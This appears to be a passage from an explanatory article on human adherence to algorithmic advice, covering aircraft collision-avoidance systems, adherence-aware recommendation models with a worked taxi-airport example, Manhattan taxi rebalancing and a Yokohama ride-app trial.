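ICAO accepts ACAS X as an alternative to TCAS version 7.1. Since March 2025, Europe has allowed aircraft with more than 19 passenger seats or a take-off weight above 5.7 tonnes to carry either version 7.1 or ACAS Xa, the variant for large aircraft, according to Aviacionline's *EU Updates Air Transport Regulations to Allow Advanced Collision Avoidance Systems*. The two systems can coordinate with each other, and ACAS Xa gives pilots familiar displays, as FlightGlobal notes. Europe does not require airlines to switch, so many pilots will continue to fly with TCAS.

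ACAS X has also entered US airspace, after 15 years of research and regulatory work, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness. Collision-avoidance systems normally stop issuing instructions close to the ground, where a descent could be dangerous. A bill introduced in Congress in February 2026 would have the FAA study whether ACAS Xa could issue instructions at lower heights, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *ALERT Act Section-by-Section* (2026).

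### Why pilots have less freedom than couriers

A pilot who rejects a TCAS instruction may fly into the path TCAS has just given the other crew, whereas a courier who rejects a good route usually loses a few minutes and doesn't endanger other couriers. Even a pilot who correctly identifies a better direction can cause a collision by taking it alone, because the other crew is already moving and the two have no time to agree on a new plan.

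An unnecessary climb of a few hundred feet is a nuisance for a pilot, while a courier who obeyed every bad route would waste hours each week. Couriers can also use knowledge of doors, customers and parking that they have built up over many years, whereas a pilot has about half a minute and, as BFU argues, no better basis for a decision than TCAS.

Exceptions exist because pilots occasionally have better information than TCAS. The system measures height above the ground directly below, so it cannot detect a mountain ahead, and a crew that has a terrain warning should act on that first. Even then, if the crew can't climb as instructed, staying level is usually safer than going down, because the other aircraft may be descending.

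## Advice computed on the assumption that drivers may ignore it

A taxi driver who follows only part of an app's plan may earn less than one who never saw it. In *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, Julien Grand-Clément and Jean Pauphilet show how to compute recommendations that account for partial compliance. Alibaba's redesigned packing software also anticipated refusals, but it handled each order separately. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet plan a whole sequence of decisions, in which one refusal can change the value of all the other advice.

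### Following half a plan

Their model is simple. In every situation, the person does what the software recommends with probability q and otherwise does what they would have done anyway:

what happens = q × advice + (1 − q) × baseline policy

Suppose a taxi driver earns $60 in an afternoon by staying in the city centre. Going to the airport earns $100 if the driver waits there for a long trip, but only $20 if the driver loses patience and leaves with an empty car. Without advice, this driver stays in the centre, and would not wait at the airport if they ended up there. If drivers followed every instruction, the best advice would be to go to the airport and wait.

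If the driver follows each instruction with probability q, being at the airport is worth 10q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + 8q. That is more than 6 only if q is above 0.5. The whole plan earns

q × (2 + 8q) + (1 − q) × 6

| Chance of following each instruction | Value of being at the airport | Earnings if the app advises the airport | Earnings with the best advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
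| 25% | 4.0 | 5.50 | 6.00 (stay) |
| 40% | 5.2 | 5.68 | 6.00 (stay) |
| 50% | 6.0 | 6.00 | 6.00 (either) |
| 80% | 8.4 | 7.92 | 7.92 (airport) |
| 100% | 10.0 | 10.00 | 10.00 (airport) |

At 40% adherence, average earnings fall below both the baseline of 6 and the full plan's 10, because on 24% of afternoons the driver goes to the airport and then leaves, which neither the plan nor the driver's own habits would produce. Raising adherence can even lower earnings. If a company trained its drivers to follow the app 25% of the time instead of 10%, their average earnings would drop from 5.68 to 5.50.

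Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that, for any adherence rate between 0 and 100%, there are problems in which the advice that is best under full adherence does worse than no advice by an arbitrarily large amount. As in the airport example, the advice leads people into a situation that they normally avoid and handle badly, and they stay there. A doctor who starts an unfamiliar treatment on a computer's advice and then manages it by old habits would be in a similar position. The proof relies on problems built for the purpose, so it does not show what usually happens.

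Partial adherence can also beat both the plan and the baseline. Suppose the driver who leaves the airport knows of a nearby hotel and earns 20 there. Following every instruction still earns 10 and ignoring them all earns 6, but following each one 70% of the time earns 10.9. This can happen only when the advice was not the best available, for example because the software had no data on the hotel.

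### How to solve the adjusted problem

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet find the best advice by treating the recommendation itself as the action. For each possible recommendation, they calculate the average reward and the chances of each next situation, taking refusals into account. The result is another Markov decision process, which standard methods can solve. The designers of ACAS X accounted for slow pilot responses in much the same way.

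value of a recommendation = q × (reward now + value later, if followed) + (1 − q) × (reward now + value later, under the baseline policy)

In the airport example, a computer would start with the last decision. At q = 0.4, recommending "wait" to a driver at the airport is worth 5.2, compared with 2 for leaving, so the app should recommend waiting. One step earlier, the app should not send a driver to the airport, because the airport is worth 5.2 and the centre is worth 6. Low adherence therefore changes the advice about going to the airport, but not the advice to wait once there. If a problem has no last decision, the computer starts with a guess at all the values and recalculates them until they stop changing.

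Advice that allows for drivers ignoring it never does worse than no advice, because the software can always recommend what the driver would do anyway. The expected result also never falls as adherence rises, so a company that has adjusted its advice no longer risks making drivers poorer by encouraging them to follow it. The best advice changes in steps as adherence changes. If adherence is high enough, the ordinary plan, which assumes drivers always comply, is still the best one, and the company may not need to adjust anything.

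Adjusting the advice is also unnecessary when one decision has no effect on the next and a single adherence rate applies to all advice. Refusals then reduce the benefit of good advice but do not change which advice is best. At Alibaba, changing the recommendation still saved time even though each order was separate, because a packer who gave up on a small box had already spent time trying to fill it. This model includes no such loss when a recommendation is rejected.

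Grand-Clément and Pauphilet tested the method on two simulated problems. In one, an operator decides when to repair a machine that gradually wears out. In the other, a doctor chooses between low, medium and high doses of a drug for a patient whose health may worsen.

| Problem | What the person does without advice | Ordinary advice is still best if adherence is at least | Largest loss from ignoring refusals |
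|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Never repairs it | 88% | 13.3% |
| Patient | Always gives a low dose | 82% | 6.5% |
| Patient | Always gives a medium dose | 51% | 1.0% |
| Patient | Always gives a high dose | 20% | Almost nothing |

The losses, measured against the best advice at the same adherence rate, depend heavily on what the person habitually does instead of following the advice. If a doctor ignores the software and gives a high dose, the patient survives but has a harsher treatment, so refusals do little damage. If the doctor habitually gives a low dose, the patient may die. An adherence rate of 60% can therefore be harmless in one clinic and harmful in another, so a company cannot judge the losses from the rate alone. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet recommend checking how any new advice would perform at lower adherence rates before introducing it, which requires only a simulation.

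### Learning the rate while giving advice

A company that introduces new software does not know how often people will follow its recommendations. In *A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations*, Faros, Dave and Malikopoulos (2023) estimate this rate as the share of past recommendations that were followed. If a driver has followed 7 of 10 recommendations and follows the next, the estimate rises from 70% to 8/11, or 73%. The program uses this estimate in Q-learning, a method that learns the value of each action by trial and error, without a model of its environment. Faros and colleagues prove that the learned values converge to the correct ones if the true rate stays constant.

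The method was also tested on a similar machine-repair problem and on one in which a shop owner orders stock. When the simulated people followed more than half the advice, the method did better than both the baseline policy and ordinary Q-learning. When they followed less, it was only slightly better than the baseline, as one would expect when people ignore most of the advice.

Counting works only when the software recommends something the person would not have done anyway. Suppose an app's early estimate of q is 0.4, but the true figure is 0.8. The app advises the driver to stay in the centre, and the driver stays. As Grand-Clément and Pauphilet point out, nobody can tell whether the driver followed the advice or their own habits, so the estimate never improves and the driver forgoes 1.92 every afternoon.

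Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice*, avoid this trap with optimism. Their program begins by assuming that people will follow everything and lowers the estimate only as far as the refusals require. It plans with the highest adherence rate that is still plausible given the data. It also estimates a separate rate for each piece of advice in each situation, which matters in the airport example. With separate rates, the plan earns

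6 + (chance of going) × (8 × chance of waiting − 4)

Whether to recommend the airport depends only on whether drivers who get there would wait. If they would, it is worth recommending even to drivers who seldom go.

If 4 of the first 10 drivers to arrive at the airport wait, the estimated share who wait is 40%, but a standard 95% confidence interval reaches up to about 70%, so an optimistic program keeps recommending the trip. If 40 of the first 100 wait, the upper limit is just under 50% and the program stops. If only 40% of drivers accept the trip, getting 100 of them to the airport takes 250 recommendations, and drivers lose an average of 0.32 per recommendation. The total loss is 80, or what a driver earns in 13 afternoons in the centre.

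Chen and colleagues prove an upper limit on the number of rounds in which the program gives poor advice while learning. Apart from logarithmic factors, the limit is proportional to H²S²A/ε², where H is the number of decisions in a round, S the number of situations, A the number of actions and ε the shortfall above which advice counts as poor. Halving ε therefore quadruples the limit. The limit for a comparable general-purpose method has H³ in place of H². The result assumes that the program already knows everything, including people's habits, except the adherence rates.

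The model also lets the software send no message. Each message carries a penalty for the annoyance of receiving it. At q = 0.8, the airport plan gains 1.92 and requires an average of 1.8 messages, because only 80% of drivers reach the point of being told to wait. With a penalty of 1 per message, the plan is still just worth sending. With a penalty of 1.1, the app should send nothing to drivers in the centre, but it should still tell a driver who is already at the airport to wait. A second version of the method starts with no knowledge, explores once and then produces good advice for every size of penalty, so users can choose how often the software interrupts them.

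### Spreading taxis over Manhattan

The airport example has one driver, but a ride-hailing company has thousands, and an area that is short of taxis needs only some of them. Brar, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Vehicle Rebalancing Under Adherence Uncertainty*, developed a method that recommends an area to every idle driver at the same time, every five minutes. A driver who refuses goes wherever they prefer. For each driver and area,

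chance of arriving = acceptance rate × (1 if recommended, otherwise 0) + (1 − acceptance rate) × own preference for the area

The acceptance rate varies by driver and changes with experience. It equals a/(a + b), where a grows each time the driver follows a recommendation and finds a passenger, and b grows each time the driver follows one and finds no passenger. A driver with a = 6 and b = 4 has a rate of 60%. If each new outcome adds 1 to a or b, a success raises the rate to 64% and a failure lowers it to 55%.

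The objective is to minimise the expected gap between the number of passengers and the number of taxis, added up over all areas:

minimise: sum over areas of the average of |passengers − taxis|

Having too many taxis in an area counts against a set of recommendations as much as having too few, partly because drivers who find no passenger become less willing to follow the next recommendation. Finding the exact best set is impractical because the number of taxis in each area depends on thousands of uncertain decisions by drivers, and there are far too many possible sets to compare.

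Brar and colleagues therefore minimise something simpler that the true gap cannot exceed:

average gap ≤ average of |passengers − average number of taxis| + standard deviation of the number of taxis

To keep the right-hand side small, the software should bring the right number of taxis on average, with as little variation as possible. Suppose an area needs 9 taxis and none will come without advice. Asking 10 drivers who each accept 90% of the time brings 9 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.9. Asking 18 drivers who each accept half the time also brings 9 on average, but with a standard deviation of 2.1. With a few further approximations, the task becomes a linear problem with yes-or-no variables, which a computer can solve within the five minutes.

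The penalty for unpredictability also acts as a bonus for sending drivers where they already want to go, because every driver must receive exactly one recommendation and the software cannot leave unreliable drivers out. The bonus is largest for drivers whose responses are hardest to predict. In this respect, the method resembles Alibaba's redesign.

The simulation covers 3,000 taxis in Manhattan. Brar and colleagues used New York taxi records from January to June 2010 to predict demand, travel times and each driver's preferences, and tested the predictions on July's records. Their model of drivers' preferences correctly predicted the area a driver went to 68% of the time. Distance influenced drivers most, while the expected number of passengers had little influence.

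| Advice | Extra requests served, constant acceptance rates | Extra requests served, changing acceptance rates |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the busiest areas | −33,615 | 2,073 |
| Matching that allows for refusals | 107,980 | 130,959 |
| Best plan that ignores refusals | 148,253 | 160,148 |
| New method without the penalty for unpredictability | 183,246 | 194,316 |
| New method | 188,977 | 202,947 |

All the figures are relative to giving no advice. Brar and colleagues report that their method served 26.7% more demand than the best alternative, but that percentage compares the two methods' gains over no advice, which the last column gives as 202,947 and 160,148 requests. The difference is 42,799 requests. If the taxis would have served 500,000 requests without advice, the new method would serve 6.5% more than the best alternative, not 26.7%. The reported 30% improvement in drivers' acceptance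 rates also compares gains. The average rate rose by 9.8 percentage points with the new method and by 7.5 with the next best.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from allowing for refusals. The plans in the table differ in their objectives too, and the one older plan that allows for refusals did worse than the best one that ignores them. Brar and colleagues do not report the cleanest test, which would be to run the new method on the false assumption that every driver obeys. Bang and colleagues made that comparison in their road simulation and found that allowing for refusals made almost no difference. The new method's lead was 27.5% when acceptance rates stayed constant, and it was no larger when they changed.

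### Taxi drivers in Yokohama

The simulated drivers in Manhattan accept or refuse advice according to the formula that the software assumes. Real taxi drivers in Yokohama, Japan, tried a simpler system. For most of December 2019, a technology company gave about 500 of them free access to AI Navi, an app that predicts demand from recent trips and suggests a route along which the driver is likely to find a passenger. Drivers could turn it on and off as they liked, with no reward or penalty. They had good reason to want it, because they spent 58% of their working time looking for passengers and typically kept 45–60% of the fares.

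In *AI, Skill, and Productivity*, Kanazawa, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2022) analysed 62,309 searches by 520 drivers. The app was on in only 5% of the searches, and 61% of the drivers never used it.

Kanazawa and colleagues compared searches by the same driver, allowing for the district and the exact date and hour, and found that the app shortened searches by about 5%. Average searches were longer with the app (15.6 minutes) than without it (11.7 minutes), but drivers tended to turn it on when passengers were scarce. A second estimate, which used the last passenger's drop-off point to help predict whether the driver would turn the app on, was similar. The passenger chooses that point, and drivers turned the app on sooner in districts they seldom worked in.

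The estimate could still be somewhat too high. The analysis treats only gaps of more than an hour between passengers as breaks, so it counts a 20-minute coffee stop as a search, whereas a driver who has just turned on the app is probably not taking a break.

The researchers ranked drivers' skill by how quickly they had found passengers in October and November. The app shortened searches by 7.4% for the least skilled third and 6.1% for the middle third, but by almost nothing for the most skilled third. That closed about 14% of the gap between the top and bottom thirds. Average fares did not change noticeably, so the app was not simply steering less skilled drivers towards short trips.

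Skilled drivers did not benefit from the app, probably because their own choices were about as good as its suggestions. Ignoring the app does not explain the result, since they followed 64% of the suggested routes when it was on, compared with 62% for less skilled drivers. In the adherence model's terms, the two groups had nearly the same q but different baseline policies, and the baseline determined who benefited.

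The less skilled drivers nevertheless used the app hardly more than the skilled ones. The University of Tokyo's *AI narrows the productivity gap* (2025) suggests that they were reluctant to embrace new technology. Kanazawa and colleagues also offer a simpler explanation, that the drivers may not have noticed the benefit. A 7% gain saves less than a minute per search, and search times vary by much more than that. Because drivers used the app so little, it saved only about a third of 1% of their total search time. Getting more drivers to turn it on would probably have saved more time than improving its routes.

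Even that might have helped the city less than it helped the drivers, because a driver who finds a passenger sooner may have reached them before another taxi did. Only about 6% of Yokohama's taxi drivers took part, and if every driver used the app, many could end up on the same streets. The method for Manhattan deals with this by coordinating its recommendations, whereas AI Navi advised each driver separately.

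### Is there one adherence rate?

Drivers in Yokohama used the app more in some places and at some times than in others, so a single compliance rate q would describe them badly. The right value of q is also unclear. Drivers followed about 63% of the suggested routes when the app was on, but it was on in 5% of searches, so they followed it in only about 3% of all searches.

*Algorithm Aversion: Evidence from Ridesharing Drivers* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that drivers on a large Asian ride-hailing platform were less likely to follow advice on where to go when it conflicted with their own past experience of that place and time, or with what other drivers were doing. Advice that departs from habit is often the most useful, so an average adherence rate will tend to overstate how often people follow the most useful recommendations.

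Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that the same calculation still works with separate rates for different situations. They also prove that if a company knows only that q lies between 0.6 and 0.9, the plan with the best guaranteed result is the one computed for 0.6. The guarantee holds even if the rate changes from day to day within that range. In the airport example, the guaranteed earnings are 6.48. But with a range of 0.4 to 0.8, the app would recommend the centre, and the company would then learn nothing about the true rate.

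The basic model also assumes that drivers decide whether to follow each instruction independently of the last. Suppose instead that 40% of drivers follow every instruction and 60% follow none. The overall rate is still 40%, but nobody goes to the airport and then leaves, and the airport plan earns an average of 7.6 instead of 5.68. Before a company gives up on an ambitious plan, it should check whether the drivers who follow the first instruction also follow the second. It might also combine the two instructions into one, such as "go to the airport and wait for the next flight", so that drivers commit to both or neither.

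When drivers copy one another, the number of taxis in an area becomes much harder to predict. If the software directs 100 drivers to an area and each accepts independently 60% of the time, the standard deviation of the number who accept is about 5. If they decide together in groups of ten, it is about 15. The Manhattan method assumes that drivers decide independently, so it would underestimate this uncertainty.

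### What would drivers do without the advice?

A record of how often people do what the software recommends does not directly reveal q, because some of them would have done the same thing anyway. If the baseline policy matches the recommendation in a share m of cases, then

recorded adherence = q + (1 − q) × m

The judge in Dane County agreed with the algorithm 69.9% of the time without seeing its recommendation and 75.5% of the time after seeing it, which gives a q of only about 19% under this formula. Chen and colleagues define their rate as the total chance that a person takes the recommended action, so the recorded agreement rate suits their model better, but they still need to know what people do when they refuse the recommendation.

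A mistake about the baseline can reverse the advice. Suppose the company believes that drivers always leave the airport unless told to wait, when in fact half of them would wait anyway. At q = 0.4, the airport plan then earns 6.64 instead of 5.68, and recommending the centre is a mistake. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet can compute advice that is safe for a range of possible baselines, but it is more cautious. Faros and colleagues need to know the baseline exactly, and it must be the same action every time so that the program can detect whether the driver followed the advice.

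The best time to measure a baseline of how drivers behave without advice is before a company introduces the software. In Yokohama, the researchers had records from the two months before the trial. A company that has given advice for years has no such records for its newer drivers, but it can approximate a baseline by withholding advice on randomly chosen days.

### When drivers learn from the advice

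All this assumes that people's habits stay the same whatever the software recommends. Chen and colleagues say their method tries to improve results without changing how people behave. But a driver who follows the advice, waits at the airport and earns 10 may go there unprompted the next day. If so, a company that still compares earnings with the old baseline of 6 will credit the software with money the driver would now earn without it.

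The Manhattan method lets acceptance rates change but keeps drivers' own preferences fixed. Its rule for updating the rates is also questionable, because it uses only the results of recommendations that a driver accepted. A driver who refuses fifty in a row therefore keeps the same estimated acceptance rate. If successes and failures count equally, the estimate for a driver who keeps accepting some of the advice drifts towards the share of accepted recommendations that led to a passenger. That share might be 30% on quiet nights, even if the driver would have found a passenger only 20% of the time alone. The driver would then appear to be losing trust in good advice because business was slow.

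Brar and colleagues' software also plans only five minutes ahead, so it never accepts a worse result now to win a driver's confidence for later. Planning for that would be much harder, and Grand-Clément and Pauphilet expect that a model in which the advice and the adherence rate continually affect each other would be impossible to solve for problems of realistic size.

Planning for low adherence can also keep it low. An app that assumes q is 0.4 tells drivers to stay in the centre, so they never discover that waiting at the airport pays. In the virtual kitchen, many players came to accept a tip that had seemed wrong until they tried it. Software designed for their first-round adherence might never have given them that tip.
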